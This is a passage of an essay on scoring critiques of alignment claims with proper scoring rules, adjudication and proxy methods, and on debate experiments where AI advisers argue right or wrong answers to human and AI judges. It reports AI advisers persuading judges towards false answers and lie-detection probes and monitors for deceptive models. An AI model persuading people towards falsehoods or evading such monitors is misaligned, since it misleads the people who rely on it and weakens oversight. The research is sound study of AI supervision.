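Suppose the organisers had written the probe question to cover five kinds of lie, and the probe reaches 90% accuracy on only two of them. The adjudicators could give a soft outcome, a resolution between 0 and 1, which here would be 0.4. The gain is then the weighted average of the gains for a true claim and a false one:

0.4 × (−0.442) + 0.6 × 0.606 = +0.187.

| Outcome | Log gain, 0.70 to 0.45 | Brier gain |
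|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.606 | +0.288 |
| 0.2 | +0.396 | +0.188 |
| 0.4 | +0.187 | +0.088 |
| 0.6 | −0.023 | −0.013 |
| 1 | −0.442 | −0.213 |

For the scoring rule to stay proper, the reader has to forecast the number that the adjudicators will assign. If *m* is the average outcome the reader expects, then the expected score for reporting *p* is

*m* × *S*(*p* if true) + (1 − *m*) × *S*(*p* if false).

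This is the formula for an ordinary yes-or-no claim with *m* in place of the probability, so the best report is *p* = *m*. A reader who sees a 45% chance that the probe passes on all five kinds of lie, a 35% chance that it passes on two, and a 20% chance that it passes on none should report 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.59. If the same reader expected a yes-or-no ruling on whether the probe passes on all five, they would report 0.45, and the organisers would be scoring an answer to a different question. The organisers therefore have to announce the scale before anyone gives a first credence.

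"40% true" could also mean that the evidence is ambiguous and the adjudicators see a 40% chance that the claim is entirely true. In that case readers can report their ordinary credence. If the adjudicators' probabilities are well calibrated, the probability a reader expects them to reach, on average, equals the reader's own probability that the claim is true. Either meaning works, but the organisers have to choose one and keep to it.

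A small change made for convenience can make a proper scoring rule improper. METR offered most of its expert forecasters $50 minus a penalty proportional to their squared error, with a minimum payment of zero. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that this floor made the rule improper. Once the penalty reaches $50, further error doesn't reduce the payment, so a forecaster can gain by ignoring a small chance of an extreme result. Rounding soft outcomes to 0 or 1 would cause a similar problem, because readers would then get the best expected score by reporting the chance that the outcome reaches 0.5.

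### The adjudicators

Adjudicators should see the question, its fine print and the report of the result, but not the critique or anyone's credences. If the critique's rhetoric persuaded the adjudicators as well as the readers, a mistaken critique could receive a positive gain. The credences would show them which critic benefits from each ruling. In a small field, some candidates will already have read the critique, so the organisers should ask before appointing anyone and choose someone else if necessary.

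The rules, including how to convert a partial success into a number, need to be fixed before anyone states a credence, and adjudicators should then apply them literally, even when the result feels wrong. In January 2026 Gasarch expected someone to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous assumption in complexity theory, by 2046. The proof came within months. He called his forecast "right literally but wrong really" because he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years. An adjudicator should still rule that the event happened by 2046. Asking for credences for several dates would have revealed the error without requiring anyone to judge what the forecaster meant.

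At least two adjudicators should rule separately, and the organisers should publish how often they agree. Suppose two adjudicators agree on 45 of 50 yes-or-no questions, and each rules 80% of the claims false. They would agree on 68% by chance, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69, which is less impressive than 90%. With soft outcomes, disagreement can change the sign of a gain. If one adjudicator rules the probe claim 0.2 true and the other 0.6, the critique has a log gain of +0.396 by the first ruling and −0.023 by the second. The average is +0.187, but the organisers should publish both gains.

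Adjudicators should mark some questions "void" instead of true or false. A question about the result of METR's second experiment is a good example, because METR doesn't trust the experiment's main numbers. An adjudicator who had to choose between true and false would probably go by the sign of the estimate, and critics would gain or lose credit for a result that may only reflect who took part. The organisers should report how many questions were voided and why, since the remaining questions may not be typical.

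The organisers should also allow a question to be reopened if the adjudicators misapplied the rule or the source turns out to be wrong, for example because the test data had leaked into the probe's training set. A later experiment with newer models isn't a reason to reopen, because it answers a different question. Complaints about procedure can have a deadline of a few months, but proof that the source was wrong should be accepted at any time. If the gains change, the organisers should publish the old and new ones together. Critics will mostly appeal against rulings that hurt them, so it's worth rechecking a random sample of undisputed rulings.

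Reopening one question can require reopening others. Researchers had used ETH to argue that many problems are hard, and Fortnow points out that these conclusions aren't false just because ETH is false. If the organisers had resolved some of them as true because of ETH, they should return them to "open" and withdraw the scores.

### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

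This hindsight bias can affect a ruling whenever the wording is open to interpretation. An adjudicator who reads that the probe scored 71% may feel that a borderline test obviously met the conditions, but might have rejected the same test if the score had been 93%. To prevent this, someone else can remove the results from the report so that the adjudicators decide whether the test qualifies before they learn the score.

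Hindsight also changes who seems to deserve credit. In his slides, Williams listed ETH and SETH as separate hypotheses and said only that he thought SETH was false. Both have now been refuted, and after October 2026 it is easy to remember him as having doubted ETH too. Only a probability recorded at the time can show what credence he gave it. *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* gives his probabilities for ETH and other open questions, so readers can check how much he doubted it.

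### When the critique changes the experiment

Suppose the critique persuades the team that built the probe. Because all their training lies came from one role-play template, they collect more varied lies, retrain the probe and pass the test. The reader whose credence fell from 0.70 to 0.45 has now moved away from the right answer, and the critic's log gain is −0.442. The critic loses credit for helping to make the claim true. If the team had cancelled the test instead, the question would have been void and the critic would have scored nothing. A critique can also bring about its own success, for example if it scares off a funder and the team tests a weaker probe as a result.

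Readers may anticipate this. A reader might give the probe a 0.45 chance if the team changes nothing and a 0.75 chance if it retrains, and think there is a one-in-three chance that it will retrain. The reader's credence after the critique is then (2/3) × 0.45 + (1/3) × 0.75 = 0.55. The shift is −0.15 instead of −0.25, even though the reader has fully accepted the critique.

The best protection is for the team to finalise the probe and the test design before any member reads the critique. The original wording requires the team to finalise the probe's weights only before the test, which leaves months for changes. If the critique then inspires a better probe, the organisers can open a second question about it and still test the original. If the original fails and the new version passes, the critic gets +0.606 on the first question, and the comparison shows how much the critique improved the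 probe. Running both tests takes little computing for a probe. When an experiment takes months of computing, the team will usually run only the improved version. The organisers should then void the original question and record the critique's influence in words.

Withholding a critique until after the test would protect the score even better, but it would mean knowingly letting the team run a flawed experiment. That is hard to justify when the result will influence whether a laboratory relies on the probe.

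## Scoring shifts while the question is still open

A laboratory that wants to know which critics to trust can't always wait for every claim to resolve. But scoring only the claims that have resolved so far, and adding the others later, can make a useless critic look good, because true and false claims often resolve at different speeds.

### What resolves first

Suppose 100 monitoring schemes are each claimed to be unbreakable, and half of the claims are true. One successful attack refutes a claim, but support builds slowly as attacks fail. So after a few years, 40 of the 50 false claims have resolved but only 10 of the 50 true ones. Readers start with a credence of 0.50 in each claim, and a critic with no insight lowers it to 0.40 by writing the same negative critique of every scheme. The log gain is ln(0.60/0.50) = +0.182 when a claim is false and ln(0.40/0.50) = −0.223 when it is true.

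| Claims scored | False | True | Mean log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved only | 40 | 10 | +0.101 |
| All | 50 | 50 | −0.020 |

The critic appears to improve readers' credences but actually makes them slightly worse. Collecting more claims that resolve in the same proportions doesn't help.

Scoring only resolved claims also gives readers a reason to misreport their credences. If a reader believes a claim at 0.50, but it has a 0.10 chance of resolving as true and a 0.40 chance of resolving as false, the reader does best by reporting 0.20, the chance that the claim is true if it resolves. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a similar problem on public forecasting sites. If a question such as whether a prime minister will leave office can close early only when the answer is yes, forecasters have a reason to start with a forecast that is too high. In one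 case, on a site that accepts only whole percentages, the best entry was 100% for an event that the forecaster thought 1% likely.

The bias can also run the other way. In the probe example, a pass and a fail both come from one test, so neither should arrive sooner. But a team whose probe fails with a score of 71% may never publish the result, and the organisers would then annul the question. Successes would be over-represented among the resolved questions, and a sound critic would be penalised when probes succeed but not rewarded when they fail. Claims about catastrophe are the extreme case. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that experts asked about a global catastrophe have little interest in a reward that would arrive after it. Nobody would be likely to score their critics then either, so in practice a claim that AI will cause such a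 catastrophe can only get a score if it is false.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) identifies this kind of selection in tests that ask AI models to forecast past events. For example, a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 can be scored in 2025 only if the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. For at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another, the answer could be inferred from the fact that the question had resolved. The paper recommends keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the evaluation date.

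For critiques, this means giving each claim a deadline and scoring a batch only after all its deadlines have passed. The claim "Nobody will publish a successful attack on this scheme by the end of 2028" then enters the average on the same day whether it proves true or false. The laboratory waits longer for its first scores, and the question is narrower than the dispute, because a scheme with no published attack by then may still be breakable.

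### Weighting the claims that resolved

Inverse-probability weighting corrects the average without waiting for the deadlines. It divides each resolved claim's contribution by the chance that a claim of its kind resolves. In the example, false claims resolve with probability 0.8 and count 1.25 times each, while true claims resolve with probability 0.2 and count five times. The 40 refuted claims then stand for 50 and so do the 10 confirmed ones:

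(50 × 0.182 − 50 × 0.223)/100 = −0.020.

This is the mean over all 100 claims. The correction reduces precision somewhat, because ten claims now carry half the weight. The 50 resolved claims provide about as much information as 32 equally weighted claims.

But nobody knows the two probabilities. The organisers see 40 refuted claims, 10 confirmed claims and 50 open ones, and they would see the same counts if most of the open claims were false. Small errors in the estimated probabilities also matter. If the organisers put the chance that a true claim resolves at 0.25 instead of 0.20, the weighted mean becomes +0.002 and the critic looks harmless. Records of older disputes could help if claims with similar costs and subjects resolved at similar rates, but alignment research has few such records. Without any assumption about the open claims, the organisers can say only that the true mean lies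 between −0.061, if all 50 are true, and +0.142, if all 50 are false.

The organisers can supply the missing probability with a lottery, drawing 10 of the 50 open claims at random and paying for an investigation thorough enough to settle them. An average draw contains eight true claims and two false ones. Counting each drawn claim five times and each of the 50 resolved claims once gives −0.020 again. A lottery also gives readers a reason to report their credences truthfully. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards truthful reports when verification is unlikely, and gives the example of asking people whether ten studies would replicate when only one may ever be repeated. This works because the lottery selects claims without regard to their answers. A lottery can't help with claims that no amount of money can settle yet.

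### Indicator questions

For those claims, the organisers need a stand-in for the outcome. *Save 2050* (2026) proposes a platform to collect predictions about matters such as the global order in 2050, and compares the problem to futures trading, where traders settle gains and losses daily at market prices instead of waiting for the goods to arrive. The platform would similarly score long-range predictions at intervals, using staged indicators and the consensus of later forecasters.

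An indicator is a short-term question whose answer should bear on the long-term claim. The probe test could be an indicator for the claim that probes of this kind will catch lies told by the most capable models of 2035. Before seeing the critique, the reader gives that claim a 0.60 chance if the 2027 test succeeds and 0.20 if it fails. With a credence of 0.70 in success, the long-term claim gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. After the critique, with a credence of 0.45, it gets 0.38. If the probe fails, the organisers use 0.20 as a soft outcome, and the log gain on the long-term claim is

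0.2 × ln(0.38/0.48) + 0.8 × ln(0.62/0.52) = +0.094.

If the probe passes, they use 0.60 and the gain is −0.070.

This assumes that 0.60 and 0.20 correctly describe how much the test reveals about 2035, which is also unresolved. The choice of indicators matters just as much. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, while superforecasters gave it 9.7%. Superforecasters came closer on the cost of green hydrogen and on carbon capture. Anyone who picked the indicators afterwards could make either group look more accurate. Across all the resolved questions, people's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so good scores on indicators were little help in deciding whose view of 2100 to trust.

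Using an indicator settled by an experiment mostly avoids the persuasion confound, because rhetoric can't change a test result. But persuasion can still affect how readers link the indicator to the claim. If readers state that link only after reading the critique, a skilled critic could convince them that a test likely to fail is decisive, so the organisers should record the link beforehand. The indicator can't be used to fairly score a critique that attacks the link itself, for example by arguing that a test in 2027 is no evidence about 2035. Indicators that depend on someone's opinion are also vulnerable to persuasion. For example, one of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the arguments he reads could influence his answer.

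### A later forecast as the outcome

The organisers can also ask experts for a forecast some months later and use it as a proxy outcome. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out when this is legitimate. Their version of the Brier rule penalises the squared distance between a forecast and the proxy. For a reader who moves from *b* to *a* when the proxy is *p*, the gain is

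(*b* − *p*)² − (*a* − *p*)².

If a later panel gives the probe a 0.30 chance, the critique that moved the reader from 0.70 to 0.45 has a gain of 0.16 − 0.0225 = +0.1375. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the rule is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased. This means that the proxies for claims with a true probability of 0.30 must average 0.30, though individual proxies can be wrong.

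For their own proxy, they took the average forecast and moved it further from 0.50, so that 0.70 became about 0.84. An average tends to be too close to 0.50 when each forecaster has only part of the evidence. For example, a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Two people each toss it once in private and see heads, so each gives heads a 0.68 chance on the next toss, and their average is also 0.68. If they knew both results, they should say 0.76.

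They tested the method on 98 geopolitical questions from a forecasting tournament. With 30 questions, the proxy scores identified the better of two forecasters with an estimated probability of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy scores did slightly better than the outcome-based scores, presumably because they varied less. That is useful when luck dominates a single critique's score. But all the questions were due to close within ten months, and a proxy that works over that period may be badly biased for a claim that stays open for decades.

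The bias most likely to matter here comes from the critique itself. If the experts who supply the proxy have read it and fallen from 0.70 to 0.45 like everyone else, then *p* equals *a*, and the gain is the +0.0625 that persuaded readers already expected, even if the critique was wrong. The organisers would then be rewarding the size of the shift, which brings back the persuasion confound. The gain is positive even if the panel is only partly persuaded, as long as it moves more than halfway, to below 0.575.

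### Predicting another group's forecast

A panel with nothing at stake may not try very hard. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give forecasters a reason to work on questions that may never resolve. They divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. If people expect the other group to do careful work, their best strategy is to look for the right answer themselves.

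The assumption is that careful work will lead both groups to the same answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all their answers match. They could all write 0, all spend a minute searching and write 100 million, or all build a serious model and write 500 million. Each of these outcomes is stable because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, and that it leads to 500 million, only that answer remains stable.

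In their experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten short-term quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Those rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as those rewarded for matching the real outcomes, and both groups beat people with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse. Lehmann objects that the participants were predicting people whom they probably considered better forecasters than themselves and who were not predicting them in return. The result is therefore better evidence for proxy scoring than for having two groups of alignment researchers predict each other.

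*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring for long-run risks, where feedback is slow. Applying it to readers of critiques would be a mistake. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters gain by ignoring information the other group lacks. A reader who has seen the critique and must predict the credence of a group that hasn't would score best by reporting 0.70, however convincing the critique was. If both groups have seen it, a reader who spots the error but expects the others to miss it would score best by reporting 0.45. Readers should keep stating their own credences, and the organisers should use reciprocal scoring only to motivate the panels that supply the proxy.

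Scoring by agreement also favours whatever people can easily agree on. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of students grading essays. In their model, every grader measures length correctly, 90% judge the writing correctly and 70% judge the quality of the content correctly. Two graders therefore always agree on length, but agree on writing 82% of the time and on quality only 58% of the time. Graders paid for agreement would earn the most by grading on length. Two panels that had read the same critique could likewise match each other best by judging how confident and polished it sounded, so the persuasion confound would return, stronger than before.

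Some people do exploit such schemes. Lehmann describes an experiment in which online workers paid for matching one another quickly learned to coordinate on false reports, while workers on fixed pay were more truthful. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020) got better results with a subtler form of agreement scoring in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*. Over one week, 891 workers forecast 18 events, and those paid daily based on other people's forecasts updated more often. But the two groups whose pay depended only on real outcomes were generally the most accurate.

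The choice of panel can also favour one side. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people in the 2022 tournament who best predicted other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. A panel chosen for that skill would tend to favour critics who argue that a risk is exaggerated, whether or not those critics are right.

### Markets that settle themselves

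Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let a market supply its own outcome. It runs as follows:

1. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and give a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last participant's report takes the place of the outcome.
4. Earlier participants earn the log gain of their report over the one before it, measured against that final report. The last few receive a flat fee.

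If the organisers want to score about 20 participants and pay the last 10 a flat fee, they close the market with probability 1/30 after each report. Each participant then has about a 29% chance of getting the flat fee.

The flat fee addresses the incentive to mislead later participants. A participant whose pay depends on the next person's report may try to mislead that person, and exaggeration is especially profitable because two confident reports that agree score higher than two hesitant ones. When the final participant has seen enough new evidence from the people in between, one early exaggeration hardly affects the final report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants are perfectly rational, start with the same prior beliefs, and have evidence that is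 independent given the true answer.

A published critique violates the last assumption, because every participant who arrives after it has read it. If the critique moves the market from 0.70 to 0.45 and the final participant also says 0.45, its log gain is +0.135, the gain a reader persuaded by it would expect. Twenty more participants won't correct a shared mistake unless some of them bring evidence from elsewhere. Abramowicz's deliberative market, which pays traders according to a later forecast, has the same weakness.

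Srinivasan and colleagues also consider running two markets on the same question, where each market settles the other and participants in one can't see the reports made in the other. That would keep the critique out of the market that scores it. But participants would then have a reason to hedge towards what an outsider would believe, unless those in the other market had gathered plenty of evidence of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues name experiments with real participants as the most important next step.

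### A panel that hasn't read the critique

The organisers can keep the confound out of a proxy by keeping the critique from the people who supply it. They recruit a panel before the critique circulates. Some months later, they give the panel the question, its fine print, the team's report and any new experimental results, but no commentary, and ask each member for a credence. Members also say whether they have heard the critique's main point, and the organisers exclude those who have when calculating the proxy.

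Such a panel has the opposite fault. If it has learned nothing new, it will still give 0.70, and the critique's gain will be −(0.25)², or −0.0625, however good the critique was.

| Panel | Its credence | Brier gain, 0.70 to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the critique and believed it | 0.45 | +0.0625 |
| Hasn't read it, no new evidence | 0.70 | −0.0625 |
| Hasn't read it, saw similar probes fail | 0.30 | +0.1375 |
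| Hasn't read it, saw similar probes succeed | 0.85 | −0.1375 |

The first two rows don't show whether the critique was right. The proxy becomes informative only once the panel has evidence that didn't come from the critic, so asking the panel before then is worse than not asking.

The panel might find the flaw without seeing the critique. Karger and colleagues calculate how likely a group is to miss information that each member has an independent chance of finding, and the same calculation applies here. If each member has a 10% chance of noticing that all the lies in the training data came from one role-play template, a panel of 22 who share their findings will notice it 90% of the time. If each has a 1% chance, the panel will notice it only 20% of the time. A panel that hasn't seen the critique therefore undervalues the most original criticism, which is often what a laboratory most needs.

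Giving the panel the critique's facts without its argument helps with this. Someone outside the dispute can list the checkable statements, such as the one about the template, verify them and add them to the panel's material alongside facts that the probe's developers consider relevant. A critic can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention. The organisers could give the list to half the panel and compare the two halves. This method doesn't help with a critique that contributes only reasoning, because the panel mustn't see the reasoning. Scoring such a critique has to wait for an outcome or an indicator.

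### Reporting the three kinds separately

Because a proxy can fail in either direction, its scores shouldn't share an average with scores from real outcomes. *ForecastBench* keeps a similar distinction by giving a forecast on a market question a definitive score only once the question has officially resolved. For critiques, the organisers should publish resolved, proxy-scored and open shifts side by side. In the example with 100 monitoring schemes, if a panel that hadn't read the critiques assessed 30 of the 50 open claims and gave them an average credence of 0.60, the report on the critic would look like this:

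| Status | Claims | Mean shift | Mean log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 50 (40 false, 10 true) | −0.10 | +0.101 |
| Proxy-scored | 30 | −0.10 | −0.061 |
| Open | 20 | −0.10 | none yet (between −0.223 and +0.182) |

Averaging the first two rows would give +0.040 and make the critic with no insight look mildly useful. Reporting them separately shows that the two gains have opposite signs, so the claims that resolved early may not be typical. The report should also state who supplied the proxy, when, and whether they had seen the critique. When a proxy-scored claim resolves, it moves to the first row, but the organisers should keep its old proxy gain on record. Comparing the two gains is the only direct way to find out how far to trust the panel on the claims that are still open.

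## What experiments have found about shifts and truth

Researchers have often recorded people's beliefs before and after an argument about a question whose answer the researchers already knew. Most of these experiments test ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A judge hears either two debaters arguing for opposite answers or a single adviser arguing for one answer, which is wrong about half the time. The judge corresponds to the reader of a critique, and an adviser who disagrees with the judge's first answer corresponds to the critic.

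### Being right and gaining information

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, calculated something very close to the gain. Nineteen people at New York University, most of them student debaters, took turns at debating and judging. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges hadn't. Judges stated a credence before the argument began and again after each round, and they decided when to stop. Their score was

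log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final credence in the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The first term is the log score in bits (one bit is 0.693 of the natural-log units used for the probe). The second term gives judges a reason to stop once another round is unlikely to teach them enough. Debaters scored log₂ of the judge's final credence in whichever answer they were defending, so they were rewarded only for persuasion.

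| Setting | Sessions | Judge right | Bits gained per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 0.09 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | 0.01 |
| Two AI debaters (GPT-4) | 87 | 78% | 0.00 |
| One AI adviser (GPT-4) | 76 | 80% | 0.01 |

The last column is the log gain from the first credence to the last, averaged over the rounds. A whole debate between humans gave the judge between 0.2 and 0.25 bits, or about 0.15 in natural-log units. The probe's reader expected almost the same gain from the critique, 0.135 in natural-log units.

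Judges who heard one human adviser were right 74% of the time but gained almost nothing. If they had started at 50% and put 74% on their chosen answer every time, they would have gained 0.17 bits. They lost most of that by being too confident when they were wrong. Counting only right and wrong answers would not have shown this. With the length penalty included, the average judge in every setting except human debate would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping there.

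Michael and colleagues also reviewed the wrong judgments by hand to find their causes. They attributed only 8% to rhetoric and style, both in debates and with single advisers. With a single adviser, the most common cause (52%) was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence from an adviser who was hiding it. Each group had only about 25 errors, so these percentages are rough. But they suggest that leaving out evidence misleads more people than rhetoric and style do, and hiding the critic's name or evening out the style won't help with omissions.

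### Arguing against a belief

Those judges started with no opinion because they hadn't read the story, but people who read a critique usually already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. Each judge called a claim true or false, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, spent about 11 minutes with one or two advisers run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again.

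In 223 of the single-adviser sessions, the adviser argued against the judge's first answer. Of the judges who had been wrong, 75% switched to the correct answer, while 51% of those who had been right abandoned it. Arguments for the correct answer therefore persuaded judges more often, but most judges had been right to begin with, so harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones and accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

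The switching rates imply a break-even point. If a share *w* of the beliefs under attack are wrong, the helpful and harmful switches balance when

0.75 × *w* = 0.51 × (1 − *w*),

which gives *w* = 0.40. In the experiment, 37% of the attacked beliefs were wrong. A critic who attacks beliefs more or less at random can therefore do harm even if readers find true arguments more convincing than false ones. Choosing the right targets matters at least as much as arguing well.

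The same advisers also had opposite effects on the two groups of judges.

| Judges | Adviser right: switched to the correct answer | Adviser wrong: gave up the correct answer | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 77.5% | 60.5% | 65.5%, 52.6% |
| Sceptical | 72.1% | 39.1% | 59.8%, 65.4% |

A critic would have looked harmful if scored on the mainstream judges but useful if scored on the sceptical ones. Each percentage comes from only 40 to 76 sessions, and some of the switching was noise. When the adviser agreed with a correct first answer, 10% of judges still abandoned it. But the difference between the two groups is large enough that organisers should report who their readers were and what they believed at the start.

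Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their quiz experiment, this time with money at stake on both sides. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and human persuaders earned more when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had to defend. The 888 quiz takers answered two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and future events. Nobody gave an answer before the persuasion started, so the comparison is with a group who took the quiz alone. A later study replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DeepSeek v3 and changed some of the questions.

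| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader right | Persuader wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 0.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | −1.5 points |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | −4.6 points |

The human persuaders did exactly as much harm when they were wrong as good when they were right. Claude was more persuasive whether right or wrong, and the small average loss among its readers was well within the margin of error. Claude would have had to be right about 55% of the time for the good to offset the harm, and DeepSeek about 68%.

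Truth still had an advantage. Readers who are already right 70.2% of the time can improve by at most 29.8 points, but they can lose 70.2. Claude achieved 41% of the possible improvement when it argued for right answers and 22% of the possible damage when it argued for wrong ones. The human persuaders achieved 26% and 11%. Relative to the change that was possible, false arguments were about half as effective as true ones, but readers' accuracy could fall more than twice as far as it could rise.

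If a developer makes an AI critic more persuasive without making it right more often, its readers may end up with less accurate beliefs, and nobody could tell this from how far their credences shifted.

### A reply from the other side

Adding a second adviser to argue the opposite case changes these results. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisers and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change, and debate outperforms a single adviser by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

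Judges changed their answers less often after a debate (24% to 28% of sessions, depending on their prior views) than after hearing one adviser (35% to 38%), mainly because they kept correct answers more often after a debate. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. Judges corrected wrong answers at similar rates in both formats. Scoring the formats by how far they moved judges would therefore have favored the single adviser, even though debate was the better format.

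Rahman and colleagues also measured how far confidence moved towards the truth. Debate moved it about 15 points closer in both groups of judges. A single adviser moved it 7 points closer among sceptical judges and 13 points further away among mainstream ones. This measure counts points, so it has the same fault as the linear score, but the Brier penalties also favour debate. Final answers had an average penalty of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser, while always answering 50% would give 0.25.

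Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of subjects and much newer debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges in each group held a mistaken general belief about the technology, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words, and each of the 507 human judges saw only one session.

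| What judges saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the change in the first row is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it is less impressive than it looks because those judges started 9 points below 50%. They could have gained as much by ignoring the debate and tossing a coin. The percentages imply about 92 judges in that group and 80 in the single-adviser group, so few that the 9-point gap between their final accuracies could be chance. The better evidence is that all four groups who saw a debate ended above 50%, while the group with one adviser didn't.

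Other experiments suggest that debate works better than a single adviser when the speakers are skilful. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as developers made debaters more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. Michael and colleagues had seen the same tendency when comparing skilled humans with GPT-4. Judges were more accurate with human debaters than with AI ones (84% against 78%), but less accurate with a human adviser than with an AI one (74% against 80%). One reason was that GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, and 74% when it defended the right one. Quiz results from Claude, a newer model, show no such weakness.

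This is a good reason to let the probe's developers answer the critique, and to record the reader's credence again afterwards. Log gains are additive, so the organisers can still score the critique and the reply separately. If a critic's gains disappear after the reply, the critic was probably relying on what the critique left out.

A single reply from a critic may be enough to help a judge. *When does debate help a weak judge* reports on AI judges who had to decide whether another model's answers to coding and logic problems were correct. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rounds left the judges about as accurate as before. Criticism helped if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge treated the criticism as a reason to check the work and not as testimony from an authority. Both conditions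 are easy to state for a logic problem, but in the dispute about the probe, nobody knows which critics meet the first one. The scores are meant to find that out.

### Who does the reading

The method needs many readers, and alignment researchers are busy, so it's tempting to let AI models do the reading. Carro and colleagues' results are a warning against that. They gave the debates to several models as well as to people, with these results for models that had received no instructions about what to believe:

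| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. All six models are weaker than the best ones of December 2026, so newer models may well read arguments better. But most of these judges started with high accuracy, probably because the facts were in their training data, and an argument can't add much when the judge already has the right answer. Even with better models, therefore, a test on settled questions shows little about how the same model would respond to a critique of an open claim.

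Carro and colleagues tried to get round this by instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the correct or the mistaken general view of a technology. With the mistaken view, it was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after, while with the correct view it went from 91% to 93%. Hearing both sides seems to have strengthened the view it was given. Although the instructions also told the model to change its mind if it heard strong reasons, it may have been playing the assigned role more than weighing the arguments. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people. These judged 78.5% of the COVID-19 claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for humans and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona.

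In Carro and colleagues' debates, the human judges were right more often when they were more confident, but they were overconfident. About 61% of final answers were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of 85 or more. The log rule would heavily penalize readers like these for their mistakes, and part of a critic's score would reflect the readers' overconfidence.

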